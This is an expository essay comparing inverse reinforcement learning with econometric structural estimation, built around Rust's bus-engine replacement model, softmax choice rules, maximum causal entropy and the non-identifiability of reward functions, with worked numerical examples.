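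Rust also asked whether Zurcher looked ahead at all. He estimated the model again with a discount factor of zero, so that Zurcher would weigh the price of an engine only against the current month's costs. The model can then explain why he ever buys an engine only if running costs rise very steeply with mileage. For the 1975 buses, the estimated rise is about $70 a month for every 5,000 miles, so an engine with 300,000 miles on it would cost some $4,200 a month more to run than a new one. Rust considered such costs implausible, and this is probably the best reason to think that Zurcher looked ahead.

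The statistical evidence is weaker than Rust's wording suggests. He wrote that the data "clearly reject" the hypothesis that Zurcher was short-sighted, but the p-values were 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the 1975 ones. Pooling all 104 buses gives about 0.0004, though Rust's tests showed that the groups differ too much to pool. In *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, Ferrall (2021) recoded the model, found that about ten of the monthly mileage changes had been misclassified, and got a p-value of 0.078 for the 1975 buses. The archive record of what appears to be a later version, with the same title, covers all six of Rust's main tests and gives p-values essentially the same as his.

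The tests also depend on the assumption that costs are linear. For the 1975 buses, the forward-looking model has a log-likelihood 1.87 higher than the short-sighted one if costs are linear, but only 0.10 higher if they are cubic. If costs can take any shape, the difference is zero. Rust acknowledged that decisions alone can't determine the discount factor when the analyst knows nothing about the shape of the costs. Even with linear costs, he could not estimate it precisely, and 0.98 fitted about as well as 0.999999.

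Rust's model also assumes that, at a given mileage, this month's shocks are independent of last month's. An engine with a lasting hidden fault would violate this assumption. Rust found no strong evidence against it for the 1975 buses, but clear evidence against it for the newer ones.

### The demand for engines

Rust could use the estimates to predict how many engines the company would buy at prices it had never faced. For each price, he changed the replacement cost, solved Zurcher's problem again and calculated how often Zurcher would replace engines in the long run. The results for many prices gave a demand curve. A reduced-form study could not have done this, because engine prices had barely changed and the data would all have been close to a single point on the curve.

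For the 1975 buses, the model's long-run average mileage at replacement was 287,892, while the actual average was 257,336. This is a rough check of the model at the old price only.

Rust drew the curve for the short-sighted Zurcher as well. The two curves cross at the actual price, where both models had to fit the same records, and separate on either side. The short-sighted Zurcher is more sensitive to price, buying more engines when they are cheap and fewer when they are expensive. So two models that fit the past almost equally well can differ on how demand responds to price, which is what the economist wants to know. To choose between them, Rust had to rely on what he knew about the cost of running a bus.

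### Is it the same problem?

Rust called his task an "inverse" problem 11 years before Russell's abstract. He explained in a footnote that operations researchers start from an objective and work out the best replacement rule, while he started from Zurcher's decisions and worked back to the objective. Economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers are therefore both looking for a reward function that would explain the decisions they observe.

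Russell's analyst and Rust start with slightly different information. Russell's analyst has observations of behaviour in a variety of circumstances, a record of what the decision maker senses, and a model of the environment. Rust had data from one bus company, with nearly constant engine prices. He had the odometer readings but not the drivers' reports or the state of the workshop, and the preference shocks in his model stand in for this missing information. He estimated his model of the environment from the mileage records and assumed that Zurcher's beliefs matched it.

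Both analysts assume that the decision maker optimises, but economists have usually been more explicit about why real choices look noisy. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts Rust's shocks with the "wind" in Ng and Russell's model, which sometimes blows the decision maker in a random direction. Zurcher has a reason for every apparent exception, though the analyst can't see it, whereas moves caused by the wind are accidental.

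The vocabularies are further apart than the models.

| Structural estimation | Inverse reinforcement learning | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Utility, flow payoff | Reward | Payoff of an action in a state |
| Decision rule | Policy | Which action to take in each state |
| Conditional choice probabilities | Stochastic policy | Probability of each action in each state |
| Choice-specific value | Q-value | Value of an action now and good choices afterwards |
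| Multinomial logit | Softmax | Rule that makes better actions more probable |
| Beliefs, law of motion | Dynamics, environment model | Transition probabilities |
| Agent and econometrician | Expert and learner | Decision maker and analyst |
| Counterfactual | Transfer to a new environment | Prediction for conditions not yet observed |

The fields differ most in how they use the estimated reward. An economist may want to know how many engines a company would buy at twice the price, or how much worse off a tax would leave car owners. An incorrect reward can make both answers wrong even if it reproduces past behaviour perfectly. The economist also wants to know how far off the estimate might be. Rust's standard error for the rise in running costs on the 1975 buses is more than a quarter of the estimate, and that uncertainty carries over to his demand curve.

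Much of IRL is judged by how well a machine performs. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which researchers at Google inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips in Google Maps. The reward function had 360 million parameters, compared with two in Rust's linear model. The researchers judged it by the routes it recommended, whose overall quality improved by 16 to 24 per cent. Judging the routes does not require a standard error for each parameter, just as Abbeel and Ng could tolerate a wrong weight on collisions as long as the car stayed in its lane.

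This division isn't strict, since biologists who study bees also need the right reward. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, treat IRL and structural estimation as a single estimation problem, with an inner search for the best policy and an outer search for the reward that fits best. They criticise some IRL methods for sacrificing accuracy in the reward to get the policy right, and they test their own method partly by applying its estimated rewards in new environments. The inference problem is essentially the same in both fields, but an answer that meets an engineer's needs may not be enough for an economist.

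The two fields nevertheless developed largely separately, even though Russell had cited Sargent and Rust. Rawat and Rust describe the fields' origins as independent and, like O'Briant, date IRL from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. O'Briant points out that the early IRL algorithms, like Rust's, solve an MDP for each guess at the reward, but then compare feature totals instead of likelihoods. As late as October 2024, she knew of only one earlier paper that had tried to connect the fields, although Zeng and colleagues had published another the month before.

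## Why do the choices of an optimal decision maker look random?

An optimal policy normally picks one action in each state, but real records rarely show such consistency. In the log of 100 periods, the machine owner replaced a worn machine 26 times out of 50, kept it the other 24 times, and also replaced three new machines. A model in which the owner always takes the best action gives this log a probability of zero, whatever the replacement cost, unless keeping and replacing are exactly tied in both states. Since a replacement costs the same in both states, such a tie would require wear and replacement to cost nothing.

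Rawat and Rust call this problem statistical degeneracy. A single exception to the model's predictions is enough to cause it, so collecting more data doesn't help. The analyst needs a model that gives every available action a positive probability, and has to decide where the randomness comes from. Economists usually attribute it to information that the analyst lacks. IRL researchers have used both a principle for cautious prediction and a model of error.

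### Preference shocks

Rust's preference shocks solve the problem. The decision maker knows the shock $\varepsilon(a)$ to each action and still picks the single best action, while the analyst can only work out probabilities. Daniel McFadden had modelled one-off choices this way in the 1970s, and Rust extended the idea to people who look ahead. The formulas that both fields now use need three assumptions:

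- The shock is additive, so the full reward is $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$.
- Given the next state, the next period's shocks do not depend on this period's. A shock also affects the next state only through the action that the decision maker takes.
- The shocks to different actions are independent draws from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with mean zero and a common noise scale $\sigma$.

The second assumption keeps the problem small because Zurcher doesn't have to remember past reports. A driver's report that a bus is running smoothly may persuade him to wait a month, but it doesn't help him predict next month's report. He chooses the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $Q$ already averages over all future shocks.

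The third assumption gives the softmax rule. Take $\sigma = 1$ and leave out the constant that sets the mean to zero, since it cancels. The chance that action $b$ has a total below $x$ is then $\exp(-e^{-(x-Q_b)})$. Multiplying such terms together adds up their exponents, so the chance that every total is below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x}\sum_b e^{Q_b})$. For action $a$ to win with a total of $x$, its own total must equal $x$ and all the others must be lower. Adding up over all possible values of $x$ gives

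$$\pi(a\mid s) = \int e^{-(x-Q_a)}\exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_b e^{Q_b}\Big)\,dx = \frac{e^{Q_a}}{\sum_b e^{Q_b}}$$

The formula for the highest total has the same shape as the formula for a single action, with $\log\sum_b e^{Q_b}$ in place of $Q_b$. The highest total therefore averages $\log\sum_b e^{Q_b}$. For any noise scale, the value of a state before the shocks arrive satisfies

$$V(s) = \sigma\log\sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\sigma\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

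This is the smoothed Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum in the ordinary equation with a logarithm of a sum, which exceeds the maximum by at most $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. As before, applying the equation repeatedly moves any starting guess towards the same solution.

The main argument for this distribution is convenience. Rawat and Rust note that normally distributed shocks, the other natural choice, give no such formulas and require far more computation.

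In the machine example, with a replacement cost of 3 and a noise scale of 1, the solution is as follows.

| State | Action | Action value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | −7.39 | 0.90 |
| New | Replace | −9.55 | 0.10 |
| Worn | Keep | −10.23 | 0.34 |
| Worn | Replace | −9.55 | 0.66 |

The actions that are best on average are the same as before, but the owner now departs from them a tenth of the time with a new machine and a third of the time with a worn one. These departures become more frequent as the noise scale rises. At a scale of 0.1, the owner replaces a worn machine 99.98 per cent of the time. At a scale of 10, the costs hardly affect the choice, and the owner replaces 51 per cent of worn machines and 44 per cent of new ones.

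A new machine is now worth −7.28 and a worn one −9.14, compared with −9.31 and −11.38 without shocks. The owner is better off even though the shocks average zero, because the owner can act on them and tends to choose an action when its shock is favourable. Kang shows that when the decision maker chooses action $a$, its shock averages $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The owner rarely replaces a new machine and tends to do so when the shock strongly favours it, so the shock to replacement averages 2.27 in those periods. Keeping a new machine requires hardly any favourable shock, so the average when the owner keeps it is 0.11.

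### The least committed policy

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) reached the same formulas without mentioning shocks. It started from Abbeel and Ng's idea of finding a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. If the expert is imperfect, usually no optimal policy matches those expectations but many random policies do, so the analyst needs a reason to pick one.

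Their reason comes from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who proposed in 1957 that, among all the probability distributions consistent with what we know, we should use the least committed one. The measure of being uncommitted is entropy. For the choice of an action it is

$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Entropy is 0 if one action is certain and 0.69 for the toss of a fair coin. Causal entropy adds up the entropies of successive actions, each calculated using only what the decision maker could know at the time.

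Ziebart and colleagues worked with finite sequences and no discounting. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a version with a discount factor, in which the analyst looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\beta^t H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi)=\mu(\pi_E)$$

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each feature a weight and add $w\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E))$ to the objective. The expert's totals $\mu(\pi_E)$ are fixed, so the part that depends on $\pi$ is a discounted sum of $w\cdot\phi(s,a) + H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$. This is the objective of an MDP with the reward $w\cdot\phi(s,a)$ and a bonus for acting unpredictably. The weights introduced to enforce the match are therefore the weights of a reward function.

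Solving this MDP means choosing, in each state, the probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a Q_a + H(q)$. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so $Q_a - \log q_a$ is the same for every action, which makes $q_a$ proportional to $e^{Q_a}$. With these probabilities, the objective equals $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$. The probabilities are the softmax rule, and the value is the one in the smoothed Bellman equation, both with a noise scale of 1. Giving the entropy a weight of $\sigma$ produces the same rule and equation with a noise scale of $\sigma$.

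The method also has a simple rule for improving a guess at the weights. Under the softmax rule, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. In a finite record without discounting, the expected value of the next state, which is part of $Q$, cancels on average against the $V$ that the analyst subtracts one period later. The average log-likelihood of a record is therefore $w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)-V_w(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the first state. Changing a weight slightly changes $V_w(s_0)$ by the predicted total of that feature, since small adjustments to a policy that is already the best have no first-order effect. So

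$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,(\text{average log-likelihood}) = \mu(\pi_E)-\mu(\pi_w)$$

or observed feature totals minus predicted ones. (With discounting, the same holds if later decisions also count for less in the likelihood.)

Suppose each of the 50 decisions about a worn machine was the last before a factory closed, so the owner compared only the cost of keeping the machine, which is 2, with the cost of replacing it. A replacement cost of 3 predicts about 13 replacements. The log contains 26, so the analyst should lower the estimated replacement cost to 1.92, which predicts 26.

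*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has the same gradient as maximum entropy IRL when the reward is a weighted sum of features. With such a reward, an economist who maximises the likelihood of Zurcher's decisions is solving the same problem as an IRL researcher who maximises entropy subject to matching Zurcher's feature totals.

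Ziebart and colleagues tested their causal entropy method on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that hovered as well as possible, added noise to its actions and recorded five short flights. An earlier method did badly because it looked for a reward that would make these flights optimal, and no such reward existed. The causal entropy method doesn't need the flights to be optimal. The best controller for the reward it inferred performed at least as well as the noisy flights by the original standard for hovering, and often better.

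### When the environment is random too

Two years earlier, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) had applied Jaynes's principle to whole paths through the states. If each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path is then proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward, and the result is the same as with causal entropy. The model was reasonable for the paper's study of taxi routes, because a driver who turns left ends up in the street on the left.

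The two versions differ when outcomes are random. To keep the calculation manageable, the 2008 paper assumed that random outcomes have only a limited effect on behaviour. Leaving out discounting, the action values in the two versions are

$$Q_{2008}(s,a) = r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}, \qquad Q_{2010}(s,a) = r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The earlier, path version averages the exponentials of the values, so good outcomes dominate the average. Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth 0, and a gamble leads to a state worth 3 or −3 with equal probability. The causal version assigns both actions a value of 0 and predicts that people will gamble half the time. The path version assigns the gamble a value of 2.31 and predicts that people will take it 91 per cent of the time. It still predicts 91 per cent if the bad outcome is worth −5, although the gamble is then worse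 on average than the safe action.

Gleave and Toyer explain the bias in terms of entropy. The entropy of a whole path is the entropy of the decision maker's actions plus the entropy of the environment's responses. Maximising this sum rewards a policy for randomness in the environment, so a policy can score higher by choosing actions with uncertain results. Causal entropy avoids this bias by counting only the entropy of the actions.

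The bias distorts the reward that an analyst infers from people's choices. If people take the even gamble half the time, the path version can fit their choices only by giving the gamble a hidden penalty of 2.31, because it otherwise predicts that they would take it more often. A driver who is indifferent to a road with unpredictable traffic would then seem to dislike it.

### Errors around the optimal values

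*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) allows for an expert who makes mistakes. It assigns a prior probability to each reward function and uses the expert's actions to update it, which gives a distribution over reward functions instead of a single estimate. The prior can express, for instance, that most states probably carry little or no reward. With one such prior, Ng and Russell's algorithm is the special case in which the expert's policy is optimal, the analyst knows the whole policy, and the analyst reports only the most probable reward function.

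To update the prior, they assume that the expert chooses an action with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b)}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the analyst's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. This is again a softmax rule, but $Q^*$ is the ordinary action value from the original Bellman equation, with no shocks and no entropy. The decision maker may slip now, but $Q^*$ assumes perfect choices ever after. It suits someone who errs without expecting to.

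In the machine example, with $\alpha = 1$, this owner replaces worn machines 70 per cent of the time and new ones 11 per cent, compared with 66 and 10 per cent for the owner with shocks. The difference is small, but it affects the inferred costs. Suppose an analyst applies Ramachandran and Amir's rule to a very long log from the owner with shocks and knows every cost except that of a replacement. If the analyst can also adjust $\alpha$, the rule fits both percentages perfectly at a replacement cost of 3.37, although the true cost is 3.

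The gap can be much larger when some actions leave more options open than others. In an example from the 2008 paper, three equally good roads connect two towns. Say one is direct and the other two share a first stretch before they fork. Under Ramachandran and Amir's rule, the driver sees two equally good ways to set off, so the direct road gets 50 per cent of the trips and the other two get 25 per cent each. The softmax rule with smoothed values gives each road a third, because reaching a fork with two good branches is worth $\log 2$ more than being on a single road.

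Ziebart and colleagues criticized the Bayesian rule for giving equally good routes different probabilities, which can change when the trip is reversed. Their own model also predicted taxi routes somewhat better. But the extra $\log 2$ their model gives a fork needs a justification too. It makes sense if the driver will see at the fork which branch is clearer that day. If the branches are two lanes of the same road, it's hard to see why a driver should prefer a route with the fork.

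Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Some of the simulated experts had learned by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimal policy. Others planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. Neither kind of expert made the random slips that the method assumes, so the results are some evidence that it can work when experts are imperfect in other ways.

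### Where the shocks and the entropy coincide

Kang sets out the exact conditions under which preference shocks and maximum causal entropy are the same model. The two must share the same states, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor. The shocks must be independent across actions and periods and follow the extreme-value distribution with mean zero, and the weight on entropy must equal the scale of the shocks. (A different mean would shift all the action values by the same amount and change no choices.) Both models then give the same action values and choice probabilities, so they assign the same probability to every possible log of states and actions, and no amount of such data can distinguish them.

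The average shocks in the machine example show why. When the owner takes action $a$, that action's shock averages $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The average across actions, weighted by how often the owner takes each one, is $\sigma H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))$. With a new machine, the owner gains an average of 0.33 a period from favourable shocks, and the entropy of the owner's choice is also 0.33. With a worn machine, both figures are 0.64.

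The equivalence doesn't hold for Ramachandran and Amir's rule, or for the 2008 path version when outcomes are random. It also fails if the shocks persist. They seemed to persist among Rust's newer buses, so the softmax rule is an approximation for those buses even if Zurcher's exceptions were all due to information that Rust lacked.

### Information, variety or mistakes

A model can fit the owner's choices perfectly without explaining why they vary. In Rust's account, they vary for good reasons that are missing from the log. Taken literally, the entropy bonus means that the owner prefers variety, and Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. Gleave and Toyer instead describe the bonus as a way of modelling random mistakes.

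Ziebart and colleagues proved that, among all forecasts, the policy with the most causal entropy has the smallest prediction loss in the worst case consistent with the expert's feature totals. The proof does not assume that the decision maker enjoys randomness. This is a good reason to forecast with the softmax rule, but it does not show what motivates the decision maker.

The owner's motives matter when someone wants to help. Suppose a consultant proposes always keeping a new machine and always replacing a worn one. The table gives the value of having a new machine before and after adopting this rule, for three owners whose logs would look identical.

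| Why the owner's choices vary | Value now | Value under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Information that the log lacks | −7.28 | −9.31 |
| A taste for variety | −7.28 | −9.31 |
| Mistakes | −11.73 | −9.31 |

The first owner loses 2.03 because the rule prevents the owner from acting on what only the owner can see. An owner who enjoys variety loses the same amount. The owner who makes mistakes has the same machine costs as the others but gets no benefit from departing from the best policy, and so gains 2.42 from the rule. An analyst who has only the log can't tell whether the consultant's rule helps the owner.

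If Rust had obtained the drivers' reports, he could have tested whether they explained the exceptions. Adding them to the state should have made Zurcher's choices look less random if he had acted on them, but not if the exceptions were slips. None of these accounts allows for errors that consistently favour one action, such as always putting off a replacement for too long.

### When information is costly

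The softmax rule can also arise because finding the best action takes effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) pointed out that nobody had given a clear economic or psychological reason why shocks should follow the extreme-value distribution, and derived the rule another way. In its model, the decision maker does not know the payoffs of the actions but has prior beliefs about them, and can learn more before choosing. The effort this takes is proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of those beliefs, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions the decision maker has to ask. Removing all uncertainty is rarely worth the effort, so the decision maker still makes some errors.

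If action $i$ has a true payoff of $v_i$ and $\lambda$ is the unit cost of information, the decision maker chooses it with probability

$$P_i(v) = \frac{P_i^0\,e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\,e^{v_j/\lambda}}$$

where $P_i^0$ is how often the decision maker chooses the action overall, across all the payoffs that seemed possible beforehand. When these overall probabilities are equal, they cancel and leave the plain softmax rule. This always happens if the decision maker cannot tell the actions apart before looking into them. Otherwise the rule favours actions that looked good from the start.

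One of their examples is a commuter who can take a bus or a train. The bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow. Suppose the train is always worth 0.5 and information costs 0.5 a unit. If the bus is fast on half of all days, the commuter takes it on 73 per cent of fast days and 27 per cent of slow ones, as under the plain rule. If it is fast on 60 per cent of days, the commuter checks less carefully and favours the bus, taking it on 87 per cent of fast days and 48 per cent of slow ones. An analyst who fitted the plain rule to these choices would wrongly conclude that the commuter likes buses for their own sake, by an amount worth 0.46, when the commuter favours the bus because of a reasonable belief about how often it is fast.

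This account also avoids the difficulty with the two lanes. Suppose the company paints half its red buses blue, and the commuter knows that both colours are equally fast. The plain softmax rule treats the second colour as a new option. If the bus is fast on half of all days, the change cuts the train's share of trips on those days from 27 to 16 per cent. In Matějka and McKay's model, the commuter ignores the colour and takes the train as often as before.

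They also show that adding an option can make people more likely to choose an existing one, perhaps because it gives them a reason to investigate. Preference shocks can't produce this effect, whatever their distribution. So an analyst could sometimes tell the two accounts apart, but would need to see people choose from different sets of options. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) nevertheless established a general equivalence between discrete choice models and rational inattention models. The softmax rule is the best-known case of this equivalence.

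Matějka and McKay's commuter makes one decision. Rawat and Rust point out that the derivation does not carry over directly to repeated decisions, because what a person learns today is still useful tomorrow. If the machine owner pays for an inspection this month, the result will also help with next month's decision. The state would therefore have to include the owner's current beliefs about the machine, which would make the MDP much larger.

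Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2017), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, solved a general class of these repeated problems. Their decision maker follows a rule much like the one in Rust's model, but is also biased towards a default that does not depend on the actual state. This model fits records of choices exactly as well as Rust's kind of model but makes different predictions for new conditions. For example, suppose the bus became less reliable and was fast on only half of all days. An analyst who assumed the commuter had a fixed liking for buses would still expect the commuter to take 87 per cent of the fast buses, whereas the inattentive commuter would take 73 per cent.

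## Can decisions reveal a single reward function?

Decisions alone never identify a single reward function, however many the analyst records, so choosing one requires a further assumption. If that assumption is wrong, some predictions will be wrong and others will be unaffected. How many reward functions fit the decisions depends on whether the decision maker always takes the best action or only tends to.

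### When every decision is the best one

Suppose that the decision maker follows a policy $\pi$ without exception and the analyst knows what $\pi$ prescribes in every state. Ng and Russell found a necessary and sufficient condition for a reward function to make such a policy optimal. As Choi and Kim restate it, no single departure from the policy may pay:

$$Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q^\pi(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

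Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ ever after. Checking single departures is enough, for the same reason that policy iteration can stop when no single change helps. Because the policy is fixed, its value is just a weighted sum of rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality. In matrix form,

$$r_\pi - r_a + \beta\,(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1} r_\pi \;\ge\; 0 \qquad\text{for every action } a$$

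where $r_\pi$ lists the reward in each state for following the policy, $r_a$ lists the reward for taking action $a$ instead, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the matching transition probabilities. The term $(I-\beta P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$ is the value of the policy from each state.

This gives two inequalities for the machine owner who keeps new machines and replaces worn ones. Let a replacement cost $c$ and let a worn machine cost 2 a period, as before. The policy is worth $-3.10c$ from a new machine and $-3.79c$ from a worn one. Replacing a new machine would leave the owner $0.69c$ worse off, so $c$ can't be negative. Keeping a worn machine for one more period would leave the owner $2-0.38c$ worse off, so $c$ can't exceed 5.27. Every replacement cost between 0 and 5.27 produces the same log.

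If the analyst doesn't know the cost of running a worn machine either, the condition implies only that a replacement costs between 0 and 2.64 times that amount. Setting both costs to zero is also a solution. Every problem has a solution of this kind, because when all rewards are zero, every policy is worth the same, so any policy is optimal and the inequalities hold as $0\ge 0$. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point to another useless solution, which rewards the decision maker for taking the observed action and gives nothing for any other, so it explains the owner's behaviour only as a preference for that behaviour.

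*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and offers a rule of thumb for choosing among the solutions. The chosen reward should make the observed policy beat its rivals by as wide a margin as possible, and it should be small:

$$\max_r\;\sum_s\Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-\max_{a\neq\pi(s)}Q^\pi(s,a)\Big]-\lambda\sum|r|$$

The reward must satisfy the inequalities, and no reward may exceed a fixed bound, since otherwise the analyst could widen the margin indefinitely by scaling up the rewards. The problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the penalty $\lambda$ pushes most rewards to zero. This suited one of Ng and Russell's test problems, in which only one state carried a reward.

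The linear program works badly for the machine example. Suppose only the replacement cost is unknown. The two margins add up to $2+0.31c$, which grows with $c$, so without a penalty the program returns 5.27, the one cost at which the owner is indifferent between replacing a worn machine and keeping it. With $\lambda$ above about 0.16, it returns 0. It never returns the true cost of 3, because a linear program with one unknown gives a solution at an end of the permitted range. If all four rewards are unknown and there is no penalty, the program assigns the largest permitted reward to each action in the log and the largest permitted loss to each of the others. This is a stronger form of Cao and colleagues' useless solution. Ng and Russell's original version avoided it by making the reward depend only on the state, so that the owner's actions had to be explained by the states they led to.

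### What choice probabilities add

An owner whose choices vary gives away more. Under the softmax rule, the log of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference between the action values, divided by the noise scale:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\sigma}$$

With a noise scale of 1, an owner who replaces 66 per cent of worn machines must value replacing one about 0.67 more than keeping it. A perfectly consistent owner would replace every worn machine, which would show that replacing was better but not by how much.

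Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, proved that this step works for a wide class of shock distributions, although only the extreme-value distribution gives such a simple formula. Their aim was to estimate rewards faster. The answer depends on the distribution. If the shocks were normal with the same variance, the same 66 per cent would imply a difference of about 0.76.

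The choice probabilities identify only differences between actions within a state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state. The machine has four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two unknowns remain.

Cao and colleagues show that the missing numbers are the values of the states. Choose any function $v$ of the state at all. Exactly one reward function then both produces the observed choice probabilities and has $v$ as its value function:

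$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

An action can be attractive because it brings a reward now or because it leads to rewards later. The choice probabilities show its total attractiveness, and the analyst can divide that total between present and future in any way this formula allows.

### Rewards that fit equally well

It follows that all the rewards that fit the same behaviour belong to one family. If $r$ fits, then so does

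$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')\mid s,a]-h(s)$$

for any function $h$ of the state, and no other rewards fit. To see why $r'$ fits, put it into the smoothed Bellman equation with $V(s)-h(s)$ as the new value of each state. The terms in $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]$ cancel and every action value in state $s$ falls by $h(s)$. Lowering all the options by the same amount changes no choice.

The change works like a loan at a fair rate of interest. Let $h$ be 3 for a worn machine and 0 for a new one. The owner pays 3 in every period that starts with a worn machine, but receives 2.70 one period earlier. With a discount factor of 0.9, these amounts cancel out, so the owner has no reason to act differently. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, the advance is 2.70 times the chance of ending up with a worn machine. Keeping a new machine, which has a one-half chance of wearing out, therefore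 brings in 1.35.

The table compares the true rewards with three other members of the family. The last two rows give the predicted share of worn machines that the owner will replace under each version, before and after the rate of wear falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | True rewards | $h=3$ when worn | Keeping set to 0 | Log choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep new | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | −0.11 |
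| Replace new | −3 | −3 | −1.36 | −2.27 |
| Keep worn | −2 | −2.30 | 0 | −1.09 |
| Replace worn | −3 | −6 | 2.27 | −0.41 |
| Replaced, wear 0.5 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Replaced, wear 0.1 | 79% | 91% | 49% | 66% |

All four versions fit the log perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. But their predictions for after the change differ even on whether the owner will replace worn machines more often or less often.

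The predictions differ because the loan is no longer fair. When new machines wear out only a tenth of the time, the fair advance for keeping one is 0.27. The rewards in the second column still include an advance of 1.35, so owning a new machine looks more profitable than it is, and the analyst overestimates how readily the owner will replace worn ones.

Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had studied the same kind of change in 1999 as reward shaping. As Cao and colleagues recount, they let the reward depend on the state that actually follows, and proved that adding $\beta h(s')-h(s)$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment. An advance that depends on the actual next state therefore stays fair when wear slows. The analyst's $r(s,a)$ contains only the average of this term under the old transition probabilities, so it becomes outdated when those probabilities change.

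The last column of the table comes from setting $v$ to zero everywhere, which makes the reward equal to the log of the choice probability. An owner with these rewards has nothing to gain from looking ahead, because every state is worth the same. The recorded decisions therefore fit both an owner who plans for years and one who ignores the future. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit this point to Charles Manski. The 66 per cent is unchanged because the states remain equally valuable whatever the transition probabilities are, so this reward always predicts the old behaviour. An analyst who picks it makes the same predictions as one who copies the owner's habits.

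### Fixing the reward of one action

Rust had shown by 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are not identified in general. Magnac and Thesmar worked out what an economist must assume to identify the rewards in a two-period model. Once the economist fixes the distribution of the shocks, the discount factor, and the present reward and future value of one reference action in every state, the choice probabilities determine all the other rewards. If any of these assumptions changes, a different set of rewards will fit the same data.

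Kang gives a short proof for a decision maker with no final period. Let $b$ be the reference action, whose reward the analyst knows. With a noise scale of 1, the softmax rule and the smoothed Bellman equation together give

$$V(s)=r(s,b)-\log\pi(b\mid s)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,b]$$

Everything on the right is known except $V$, and because $\beta$ is below 1 the equation has only one solution. In the machine example, let replacement be the reference action, with a known cost of 3. The owner replaces a new machine with probability 0.103, the log of which is −2.272, so

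$$V(\text{new})=-3+2.272+0.9\,V(\text{new})$$

and a new machine is worth −7.28. The same equation for a worn machine gives −9.14. The action value of keeping a worn machine is its value plus the log of the probability of keeping it, $-9.14-1.09=-10.23$. Subtracting the discounted value of still having a worn machine next period, −8.23, leaves −2, the true running cost.

Kang calls the known reward a normalisation and not a restriction, since the model can still fit any pattern of behaviour. But a wrong value can make the model's predictions wrong. Analysts often set the reward of the reference action to zero in every state, and whether this distorts predictions depends on the action. In the machine example, setting replacement to zero adds 3 to all four rewards and leaves every prediction correct, because a replacement costs the same in both states. Setting keeping to zero gives the rewards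 in the third column of the table, and it wrongly assumes that a worn machine costs the same to keep as a new one. Under these rewards, the owner would make a profit of 2.27 by replacing a worn machine, and slower wear would cut replacements to 49 per cent, when they will actually rise to 79 per cent.

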